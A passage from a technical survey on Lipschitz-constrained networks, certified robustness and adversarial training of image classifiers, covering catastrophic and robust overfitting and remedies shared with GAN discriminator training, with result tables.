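| CIFAR-10, ResNet | PGD | 99 | 49 | 100 | 55 |
| SVHN, AlexNet | PGD | 100 | 78 | 85 | 81 |
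| MNIST, convolutional | PGD | 99 | 97 | 100 | 97 |

Test accuracy rose in 27 of the 32 adversarial training cases and stayed the same in the other five. Four of those five were on MNIST, where there was little room to improve. The gains on CIFAR-10 ranged from zero to 17 percentage points. With ordinary training, only four of the ten cases improved, and none by more than five points.

Spectral normalization improved generalization. Without it, AlexNet correctly classified 98% of training images under the one-step attack but only 54% of test images. Spectral normalization raised test accuracy to 63% and lowered training accuracy, narrowing the gap from 44 points to 30. In another experiment, Farnia and colleagues assigned random labels to the training images, so that a network could only memorize them. Adversarial training alone barely slowed the memorization, but adding spectral normalization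 made it much harder.

Spectral normalization added 24% to the time for ordinary AlexNet training on CIFAR-10 but only 5% to PGD training, because it runs once per update while the attack takes many passes through the network.

These results probably overstate what the method would add to a well-tuned classifier. The main runs used no weight decay, dropout or batch normalization, because the theory did not call for them. In a separate test on AlexNet with PGD, validation accuracy was 48% with no regularizer, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalization, 55% with weight decay and 60% with spectral normalization. Spectral normalization therefore gained 12 points over no regularizer but only 5 over weight decay. Farnia and colleagues had tuned $\beta$ but reported only one setting each for weight decay and dropout. They did not combine the methods, so the experiment does not establish whether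 spectral normalization adds anything to a network that already uses the others.

The attacks are also weak by present standards. The rise from 54% to 63% is for a network trained and tested on one-step attacks, so it may not carry over to PGD. The rise from 50% to 62% under 15-step PGD is better evidence. AutoAttack did not exist until 2020, and we can't tell from the PGD results how much of the gain would remain under it.

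Some later work on classifiers has the same weakness. In *Fast Approximate Spectral Normalization for Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Pan and Mishra (2021) used Yoshida and Miyato's penalty without adversarial training and called it spectral normalization. They replaced power iteration with a faster approximation based on the Fourier transform and tested a network that recognizes traffic signs.

| Attack | No penalty | Power iteration | Fourier approximation |
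|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| One-step | 61.0 | 88.3 | 92.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 45.6 | 76.3 | 87.1 |
| DeepFool | 40.1 | 69.3 | 88.9 |

The penalty clearly improved accuracy on unaltered images, as Yoshida and Miyato would have predicted. The robustness figures are harder to believe. Even the undefended network kept at least 40% accuracy under every attack, whereas PGD reduced the accuracy of Lee and Chandrakasan's undefended network to nearly zero. Attacks that leave an undefended network this accurate are too weak to measure how robust the other two are.

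## Networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound

A GAN discriminator can work well even if its Lipschitz bound is slightly wrong. Miyato and colleagues aimed for a constant of 1, and training was stable although their treatment of convolutions did not strictly guarantee that bound. A strict bound matters more in a classifier, because it proves that no small perturbation can change the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof holds up to a stated perturbation radius. The worst-case accuracy at that radius is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy measured under an attack.

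### The margin certificate

Let $F(x)$ be the list of scores that a network gives to the classes, and suppose that $F$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ in the Euclidean norm. The proof has three steps:

1. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the list of scores by some vector $\Delta$ of length at most $L\|\delta\|$.
2. The lead of class $i$ over class $j$ changes by $\Delta_i-\Delta_j$. This is the product of $\Delta$ with a vector that contains one 1, one −1 and zeros, and has length $\sqrt2$. The lead therefore changes by at most $\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|$.
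3. Together, these limits mean that the lead falls by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$.

If the top class leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, the answer cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

Every other class scores lower than the runner-up, so the same radius applies to them too. With a margin of 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius is 0.707. The most common test radius is 36/255, or about 0.141, with pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Certifying that radius with the same constant requires a margin of about 0.2.

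That radius only allows one pixel value to change by 36 on the 0-to-255 scale, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 each. The max-norm attacks in earlier sections often changed every value by up to 8, so certified accuracy at 36/255 can't be compared with robust accuracy under those attacks.

The proof also fails if the true constant is larger than the stated one. Brau and colleagues point out that power iteration underestimates the spectral norm, which makes the certified radius too large. If each of seven layers has a true norm of 1.05 and the developer assumes 1, the network's constant could be as high as 1.41, and a claimed radius of 0.707 shrinks to 0.50. Methods that approach the norm from above avoid this. Rounding errors and bugs can also invalidate a certificate. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one published certifier that found exploitable flaws.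 In one demonstration, the certifier rated a model robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than this allowed.

### Orthogonal layers and sorting activations

To certify a useful radius, a network needs a correct Lipschitz bound and a margin that is large compared with that bound. Spectral normalization turns the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ into $\mathrm{diag}(1,1/3)$. Five such layers shrink a difference between two inputs along the second direction to 1/243 of its original size, although the guaranteed constant is still 1. GAN developers can compensate by rescaling the weights, but rescaling does not change a certified radius.

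Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, showed that the activation functions cause a similar loss. Suppose each layer of a network has a spectral norm of at most 1, and its activations are non-decreasing functions applied to each unit separately, such as ReLU or sigmoid. If the network's input gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network must be linear. A nonlinear network of this kind must therefore have a gradient shorter than 1 in some places. Anil and colleagues saw the effect in training, where constrained ReLU networks kept most of their activations positive and so lost much of their ability to represent nonlinear functions.

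They made two changes. The first was to use orthogonal weight matrices, whose singular values all equal 1, so that no direction shrinks. (Rectangular matrices can only have orthonormal rows or columns.) To find the orthogonal matrix closest to a given matrix $A$, they repeated the step

$$A\leftarrow A\left(I+\tfrac12\left(I-A^\top A\right)\right)$$

which replaces each singular value $s$ with $s(3-s^2)/2$. A singular value of 1 stays where it is, while one of 1/3 rises to 0.48, 0.67, 0.85, 0.97 and then 0.998. Anil and colleagues ran two or three of these steps per forward pass during training and at least 15 at the end, when the bound had to be tight.

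The second change was GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two, it turns $(3,-1)$ into $(-1,3)$. ReLU would return $(3,0)$ and lose the second value. Sorting only reorders the values, so the gradient keeps its length when it is backpropagated through the activation.

The absolute value function shows the difference between GroupSort and ReLU. A network that multiplies a number $x$ by the column $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, applies GroupSort, and multiplies the result by the row $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$ outputs exactly $|x|$. With ReLU and the same column, the best symmetric result from a row of length 1 is $|x|/2$, so a classifier that used this output as its margin would certify only half the distance.

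In experiments by Anil and colleagues, GroupSort networks had better accuracy and certified robustness than ReLU networks with the same constraint. They also gave higher, and therefore tighter, estimates of the Wasserstein distance. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) later proved that these networks can represent every piecewise linear Lipschitz function. However, Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

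Researchers took longer to make convolutions orthogonal. Some methods constrain the kernel after a Fourier transform, which takes a lot of computation for large images, and many don't directly support strides or grouped channels. In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) build the kernel by combining smaller orthogonal ones. Their layers support the usual options and slow ImageNet training by only about 10%. They also support the transposed convolutions that generators use to enlarge images, so developers could use them in both the generator and the discriminator of a GAN.

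### Trading accuracy for margin

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can be as accurate as unconstrained ones, although many researchers had believed otherwise. Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant produces a network with a constant of 1 that gives the same answers. The constraint limits how steep the scores are but doesn't limit how complicated the boundary between classes can be. To illustrate this, they trained a constrained network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

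They blame the loss function for much of the poor accuracy. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, a scaled version of the usual loss is

$$\frac1\tau\log\left(1+e^{-\tau y f(x)}\right)$$

where the temperature $\tau$ is normally 1. The strength with which this loss pushes a score in the right direction is $1/(1+e^{\tau yf(x)})$. Suppose one image has a score of 0.2 on the correct side and another has 0.2 on the wrong side. With $\tau=1$ the strengths are 0.45 and 0.55, so the network works almost as hard on the correct image as on the mistake. With $\tau=50$ they are 0.00005 and nearly 1. An unconstrained network can get the same effect by making its scores larger, but a constrained one cannot.

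The temperature therefore sets the balance between accuracy and large margins, with higher values favoring accuracy. With a suitable temperature, a small constrained network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 without residual connections or batch normalization. *LipSSD* (2026) applies the same temperature to an object detector, but only in the part of the loss that identifies objects. The part that places their boxes is unchanged.

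At the low-temperature extreme, the loss becomes the Wasserstein dual, and the best classifier is a WGAN critic. Béthune and colleagues proved that this critic has the largest possible average certificate, if certificates on misclassified examples count as negative. They also proved that its accuracy can be barely better than guessing, even when the classes don't overlap. Serrurier and colleagues had already corrected this weakness with a hinge term. Without such a correction, a WGAN critic is usually not a useful certified classifier.

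Other losses set the required margin directly. One method that Brau and colleagues describe adds an extra class, whose score is the second-highest score among the original classes plus $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$. The network certifies an image at radius $\varepsilon$ exactly when the extra class does not have the highest score, so ordinary classification training also trains the network to certify images.

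### Certified accuracy at scale

The best certified results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which scaled these networks to two billion parameters. Earlier designs rarely had more than a few hundred million, partly because computing an orthogonal matrix from free parameters at every step is slow. LipNeXt starts with orthogonal matrices and rotates them slightly at each update, which keeps them nearly orthogonal. Because the rotation is approximate, small errors build up, so LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch.

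LipNeXt also removes convolutions. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel with wraparound edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Its activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

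The table shows accuracy in percent, with Euclidean radii. Generated data means additional training images from a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Parameters | Generated data | Unaltered images | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
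| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | No | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 256 million | No | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

At the largest radius on CIFAR-10, generated data added 11.6 points to the 256-million-parameter network, and then doubling the network's size added only 0.9. Without generated data, the larger network did worse at that radius than the smaller one, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting.

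Size helped more on ImageNet. A separate two-billion-parameter network, trained for a radius of 1, labeled 41.0% of unaltered images correctly and certified 22.4%, while the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison certified 14.2%. Even so, a perturbation of size 1 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 color image changes each value by less than 1 on the 0-to-255 scale.

Randomized smoothing, the main alternative at this scale, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. It works with any classifier, but its guarantee holds only with high probability, and it needs thousands of forward passes per image, while a Lipschitz certificate needs one. The difference in speed is greatest in tasks such as semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich et al., 2025) reports a Lipschitz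 method about 600 times as fast as smoothing, with comparable certificates.

The calculation starts with a certified radius for each pixel's label. To change several labels at once, an attacker needs a budget whose square is at least the sum of their squared radii. Adding the squared radii from smallest to largest, until the next one would push the total above the squared budget, therefore gives the largest number of labels that could change. If every radius is 0.1, for example, a budget of 0.5 can change at most 25 labels.

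### Comparison with adversarial training

*LipNeXt* reports no accuracy under attack, so its results don't show how certified networks compare with adversarially trained ones. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds with the same attack, norm and radius. Its method chooses the Lipschitz constant $L$ automatically by making the network's confidence match its accuracy. After each epoch, it finds the divisor $T$ for the network's scores that gives the most reliable probabilities on held-out images, then divides $L$ by $T$. This tightens the constraint on an overconfident network and loosens it on an underconfident one. On CIFAR-10, $L$ settled at about 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10.

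The table shows results in percent for CIFAR-10 networks based on ResNet-18. An offset in the loss makes LiST seek larger margins.

| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, Euclidean radius 0.5 | Certified, Euclidean radius 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.95 | 0.28 | – |
| PGD adversarial training | 86.99 | 61.88 | – |
| Fixed constant of 4 | 78.17 | 51.80 | 62.12 |
| Fixed constant of 128 | 88.55 | 32.76 | 0.77 |
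| LiST, no offset | 86.59 | 43.29 | 34.52 |
| LiST, offset of 3 | 76.93 | 53.04 | 63.06 |

PGD training was 18.6 points more accurate than LiST under AutoAttack, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered images. The offset reduced the gap to 8.8 points but lowered LiST's accuracy on unaltered images by almost ten points. The constraint gives real robustness without adversarial examples in training, but less than adversarial training does.

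The last two columns use different radii, but they show how conservative the certificates are. The network with a constant of 128 labeled 32.76% of images correctly under AutoAttack at radius 0.5. It should do at least as well at the smaller radius of 36/255, but its certificates there covered less than 1% of images. AutoAttack may have missed some perturbations, but most of the difference probably comes from the certificate, which is calculated as if the network were as steep as its bound allows in the worst direction.

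### Transformers with a Lipschitz bound

The attention layers in language models have no Lipschitz constant unless something limits the size of their input. Attention compares tokens by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input, so making the input ten times larger makes the comparison scores a hundred times larger, and the layer's steepness can grow without limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

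In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with up to 145 million parameters while keeping a Lipschitz bound throughout training. They removed layer normalization, capped the size of the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), reduced the attention scores and replaced each residual sum with a weighted average. After each update, they limited every weight matrix, using spectral normalization in some models.

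In the table, accuracy is the share of next tokens in internet text that the model predicted correctly. In the bound, the size of a change is the root-mean-square (RMS) size of the vector at the token position where the change is largest.

| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary baseline) | None | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2 | 14 |
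| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5 | 292 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5 | 160 |

Matching the baseline required four times as much training text and a bound too large to certify anything. Bounds multiply from layer to layer, so raising the limit on each matrix from 1 to 16 enormously increases the bound for the whole network. The small activations suggest that the model is far less sensitive in practice than the bound allows. A much smaller transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2, so the difficulty of keeping the bound small depends on the task and the model's size.

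The constraint helped stabilize training, its original purpose in GANs. The modified transformer, which had no layer normalization, trained steadily with limits on its weights but diverged without them. The evidence on adversarial robustness is thinner. Newhouse and colleagues' main test compared two small CIFAR-10 classifiers with about 45% accuracy and Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The classifier with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly as the attack's Euclidean budget grew. The experiment did not test language models or adversarial prompts.

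### Why the bound does not cover rewritten prompts

A Lipschitz bound with respect to the embeddings would protect against tiny changes to them, but an attacker who types a prompt can only replace, add or remove whole tokens. Suppose a model has the bound of 10 from the table, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a gap of 10 between its top two next-token scores. An RMS change of $r$ in the scores has a Euclidean length of $r\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or about $224r$, so the certified radius is $10/(\sqrt2\times224\times10)$, or about 0.003. Replacing a token with an unrelated one can move its embedding by about 1.4 when both have an RMS size of 1, which is more than 400 times the certified radius.

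Adding a word also shifts every later token to a new position, so a distance that compares prompts position by position counts most of the text as changed, even if the meaning is the same. A polite rewording of a harmful request may be far from the original in embedding space, while adding "not" to a sentence changes only one word but reverses the meaning.

Brau and colleagues describe a text classifier whose certificate uses a more suitable unit, the number of edits to the input. One forward pass gives a number of insertions, deletions and replacements that is guaranteed not to change the label. The guarantee covers a few typing errors but not an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt. For a chatbot, even a valid certificate on the next token would not cover the rest of the answer, since a harmful reply and a harmless one can begin with the same word.

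## Overfitting of classifiers and discriminators, and its remedies

Adversarial training still makes classifiers more robust than a strict Lipschitz bound does, but it can fail partway through training. The classifier may learn to defeat a weak training attack and suddenly lose its robustness to stronger ones. Or it may slowly memorize its training images, becoming more robust to attacks on those images but less robust to attacks on new ones. GAN discriminators also memorize their data, and researchers in the two fields have tried several of the same remedies.

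### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD training is slow because every weight update needs several passes through the network to find the attack. A one-step attack needs only one. It moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$$

Training on this attack had a poor reputation because the network Mądry and colleagues trained this way had scored 0.0% against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, tried to fix it by starting the step from a random point within the budget. The table gives their accuracy, in percent, for a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 8/255. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

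| Training attack | Unaltered images | PGD | Training minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14 | 38.86 | 7.9 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

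The zeros come from a sudden failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one case around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack used in training rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. To detect the failure, Wong and colleagues recommend running a short PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stopping training if PGD accuracy collapses.

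A network can defeat the one-step attack if its loss peaks inside the perturbation budget instead of at the limit. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at the original image, rises to 3 halfway to the limit, and falls back to 0.1 at the limit. The one-step attack moves straight to the limit, where the network still classifies the image correctly, while PGD takes smaller steps and can stop near the peak. Consistent with this, Wong and colleagues found that successful PGD attacks on networks whose training had failed tended to lie further inside the budget than attacks on networks that had trained properly.

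Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much the loss bends by taking the cosine of the angle between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear. During the failure it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, leaving the two gradients almost perpendicular. The cosine also fell in a network with a single layer of four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

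### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned this measurement into a regularizer, GradAlign, which adds the following term to the loss on one-step adversarial examples:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[1-\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\right)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is uniform random noise within the budget. If the two gradients are $(0.3,-0.4)$ and $(0.6,-0.8)$, the term is zero, although the second gradient is twice as large. If they are $(0.3,-0.4)$ and $(0.4,0.3)$, the cosine is 0 and the term equals $\lambda$. GradAlign therefore controls the gradient's direction but not its size, whereas an input-gradient penalty controls the size.

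The next table gives average accuracy in percent over five CIFAR-10 runs, without early stopping. The training and test budgets are the same.

| Training | Unaltered, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Unaltered, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 85.16 | 0.02 | 73.76 | 0.00 |
| One step, random start | 84.32 | 45.10 | 72.18 | 0.00 |
| One step with GradAlign | 81.00 | 47.58 | 58.46 | 28.88 |
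| Two PGD steps | 82.15 | 48.43 | 68.65 | 9.92 |
| Two PGD steps with GradAlign | 81.16 | 47.76 | 61.38 | 29.80 |
| Ten PGD steps | 81.88 | 50.04 | 60.28 | 33.24 |

GradAlign prevented the failure at both budgets, but it helped two-step training only at the budget where two-step training had begun to fail. It also needs double backpropagation, which made training take about three times as long as the plain one-step method. Two-step PGD needs three backward passes per update, compared with two for the one-step method, so it is probably the better choice at 8/255. At 16/255, GradAlign's robust accuracy dropped from 28.88% to 20.56% when evaluated with AutoAttack.

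*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) began by simplifying GradAlign and found that adding noise to the training images might be enough to avoid the failure, which would take less computation. The failure also depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw none at perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. At 6/255, only the version with a random start failed, although the random start had helped on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under PGD was 0.1%, compared with 20.6% for the plain one-step attack.

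### Whether the weakened attack is a form of mode collapse

Wong and colleagues suspected that the network overfits because the attacks lack diversity. A one-step attack that starts from the original image changes almost every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, so the network may become robust only to those extreme changes. The attack would then resemble a generator that repeats a few outputs.

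Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether one-step training fails because its perturbations lack variety. They ran ten PGD steps, set every pixel's change to $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, and trained on the result. These perturbations were as restricted as those of the one-step attack, yet robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so lack of variety does not explain the failure.

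Their own explanation is that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation, because the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, some pixels hit the limit and others stop short of it, so the average length is about that of a 7/255 step without a random start. With early stopping, that 7/255 step reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% for the random start.

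Other researchers emphasize recovery from failure. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), training without a random start stayed robust if a few batches of PGD followed each failure. A random start may only delay the failure, since in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) adding one moved it from epoch 20 to epoch 70. The mechanism is still not adequately explained, according to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024).

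The failure under one-step attacks also differs from mode collapse in which player changes. In mode collapse, the generator's weights change until its outputs narrow. The one-step attack has no weights and follows the same rule before and after the failure, while the classifier changes. This is closer to what happens with an overtrained discriminator, whose gradient no longer leads the generator to better samples. Only an attacker that is itself a trained model could collapse in the GAN sense.

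### Robust overfitting

The slower failure occurs even with a strong training attack. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and ended at 48.6%, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. Accuracy on unaltered test images rose from 86.1% to 86.6%, so testing only on those images would not have revealed the problem.

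The same decline appeared on every dataset they tried. The table gives robust test accuracy in percent under max-norm PGD attacks.

| Dataset | Budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

Rice and colleagues treat robust overfitting as a separate problem from catastrophic overfitting. A stronger attack on the training images is enough to reveal catastrophic overfitting, but detecting robust overfitting requires new images. One-step training that avoids catastrophic overfitting can still lose robustness slowly, and in their experiments robust accuracy fell from 46.3% to 40.2%. GradAlign doesn't prevent this slow decline. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with it for more than 30 epochs, robustness on test images got slightly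 worse.

Early stopping was the simplest remedy. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the version of the network that scored highest. For a smaller network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, close to the 53.3% they could have got by using the test set itself to choose.

With early stopping, plain PGD training also matched TRADES, then a leading method. TRADES penalizes the network for giving different outputs on attacked and unaltered copies of an image. Plain training reached 57.7% accuracy under the attack for which TRADES had reported 56.6%. A good part of the apparent progress since 2017 therefore came from the choice of when to stop training. The drawback of early stopping, as *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) points out, is that robust and ordinary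 accuracy often peak at different times.

### Discriminators that memorize their data

A discriminator can overfit even more easily, by learning which images belong to the training set and rejecting everything else. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) found that with small datasets, the discriminator's scores for training images and generated images drifted apart, and real images it had not seen began to score like generated ones. FID improved at first and then got worse.

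As in robust overfitting, an overfitting discriminator keeps improving on its training images, and the problem shows up on held-out data. This memorization matters mainly because it harms the generator, which learns about the real images only through the discriminator's gradient. Once that gradient reflects peculiarities of individual training images, following it no longer makes the samples more realistic.

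### Weight averaging

Both fields use a moving average of the network's weights. After each training step, the developer updates the average $\bar\theta$ with the current weights $\theta$:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\beta\bar\theta+(1-\beta)\theta$$

With $\beta=0.999$, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. Averaging does not affect training, which continues with $\theta$, because only the final generator or classifier uses $\bar\theta$.

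When a GAN circles its solution, averaging its parameters cancels out positions on opposite sides of the circle. In the Dirac-GAN with a step size of 0.1 and alternating updates, the pair of parameters rotates by about 0.05 radians per step and completes a lap in about 126 steps, so an average over 1,000 steps covers eight laps. The averaged pair still circles, but at about 2% of the original distance from the equilibrium. With $\beta=0.99$, the average covers less than a lap, and the averaged pair circles at 20% of the original distance. Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* that, for a similar two-parameter game, the averaged orbit shrinks toward zero as $\beta$ approaches 1 but never disappears.

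Yazıcı and colleagues averaged only the generator's weights, as Karras and colleagues had done in 2017 without analyzing the technique. Averaging lowered FID on CIFAR-10 from 16.84 to 12.56, and from 25.51 to 19.18 with the WGAN-GP loss. In another set of runs, FID fell steadily as $\beta$ increased, from 18.14 without averaging to 15.64 at $\beta=0.99$ and 12.91 at $\beta=0.9999$. Giving all past weights equal importance worked less well, and on STL-10 it was worse than not averaging. Yazıcı and colleagues think this is because the generator's weights gradually move to a different region, where weights from long ago no longer fit.

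Averaging also reduced mode collapse caused by cycling. On a grid of 16 clusters, the ordinary generator kept dropping some clusters and returning to them, while the averaged one covered them more evenly. Averaging also helped a GAN trained with Mescheder and colleagues' zero-centered gradient penalty, which suggests that the penalty had not completely stopped the cycling. However, averaging can only find the center of an orbit. On ImageNet, it improved FID from 24.59 to 21.83, but most images remained unrecognizable.

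For classifiers, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, found that averaging consistently improved robustness, by about as much as switching from plain PGD training to TRADES. In their tests that switch was worth about one point. Combining averaging with larger networks, TRADES and smooth SiLU activations brought robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 57.20%, compared with 53.74% for the best earlier model without extra data. (Both figures are for a max-norm budget of 8/255 under AutoAttack.)

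Averaging the weights helps a GAN that cycles, but a classifier that is memorizing its data drifts in one direction, so averaging only delays its overfitting. If the weights move by the same amount at every step, an average with $\beta=0.999$ trails them by 999 steps. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) used that setting in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, with batches of 512 CIFAR-10 images, so their average would trail by about ten epochs in a run of 400. Their averaged network did lose robustness after the learning rate dropped.

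Averaging must also help in some way other than reducing overfitting, because Rebuffi and colleagues found that it still improved robustness when extra training data had eliminated overfitting. They compare it to combining several versions of the network that are equally accurate but make different mistakes. *Robust Overfitting May Be Mitigated by Properly Learned Smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) attributes the benefit to averaging finding a flatter region of the loss, where small changes to the weights increase the loss less.

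Chen and colleagues combined averaging with distillation, in which the network also learns from the softened outputs of other networks, and reported that the combination reduced robust overfitting. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that this reduction was not consistent across averaging settings, such as the starting epoch or the decay rate, and that well-tuned distillation worked without averaging.

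### Augmentation

Augmentation makes memorization harder by randomly altering the training images. It carries a particular risk for discriminators, because the generator learns to produce whatever the discriminator classifies as real. If some of the real images are turned upside down but none of the generated ones are, the generator learns to produce upside-down images.

Karras, Aittala and colleagues augment both real and generated images before passing them to the discriminator, and apply each augmentation with a probability $p$ below 1. Suppose the augmentation rotates an image by a random multiple of 90 degrees. If it were applied to every image, upright and upside-down images would be equally common, so training would not push the generator toward upright ones. When only some images are rotated, upright images remain the most common, and the generator can match the augmented real images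 only by producing upright ones. The method raises $p$ automatically when the discriminator gives too many training images a positive score, which is a sign of overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the method improved the best published FID from 5.59 to 2.42.

Augmenting a classifier's training data carries no risk of distorting a generator's training, but at first it did not seem to improve robustness. Rice and colleagues tried cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, and mixup, which blends two images and their labels. Both slowed robust overfitting, but robust accuracy under PGD at the end of training was 51.2% with cutout and 50.9% with mixup, below the 53.1% achieved by early stopping alone.

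Rebuffi and colleagues got a different result by adding weight averaging. They reasoned that averaging works best when successive versions of the network stay equally robust, and that some augmentations keep them that way even if they don't raise peak robustness. The most effective was CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another. Without averaging, its best robust accuracy was about the same as with ordinary random cropping, but when both used averaging, it was 3.06 points higher. Mixup gained only 0.91 points, and cutout, which did not stop the decline, benefited less from averaging than CutMix. Their best CIFAR-10 model reached 60.07% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

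Augmentation thus addresses memorization in both games, but a classifier needs a second technique to turn the slower decline into higher accuracy.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing discourages a network from becoming completely confident. For $K$ classes it replaces the usual label $y$, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, with a mixture that *Measuring and Mitigating Local Instability in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) writes as

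$$y^{\text{LS}}=(1-\alpha)\,y+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01.

Salimans and colleagues used one-sided label smoothing for GANs, setting the target to 0.9 for real images and keeping it at 0 for generated ones. The best discriminator's score is then $0.9\,p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+p_g)$, which never exceeds 0.9. Smoothing the target for generated images too would add a multiple of $p_g$ to the numerator. Where there are generated samples but no real data, the score would then be a constant above zero, and training would push the generator less strongly to move its samples elsewhere.

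In adversarial training, *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) used smoothed labels when updating the weights but not when computing the attack. It also tried random wrong labels, which were very effective against robust overfitting at noise rates above 0.3. However, preventing a decline in robust accuracy does not necessarily raise its peak, as the mixup results had already shown.

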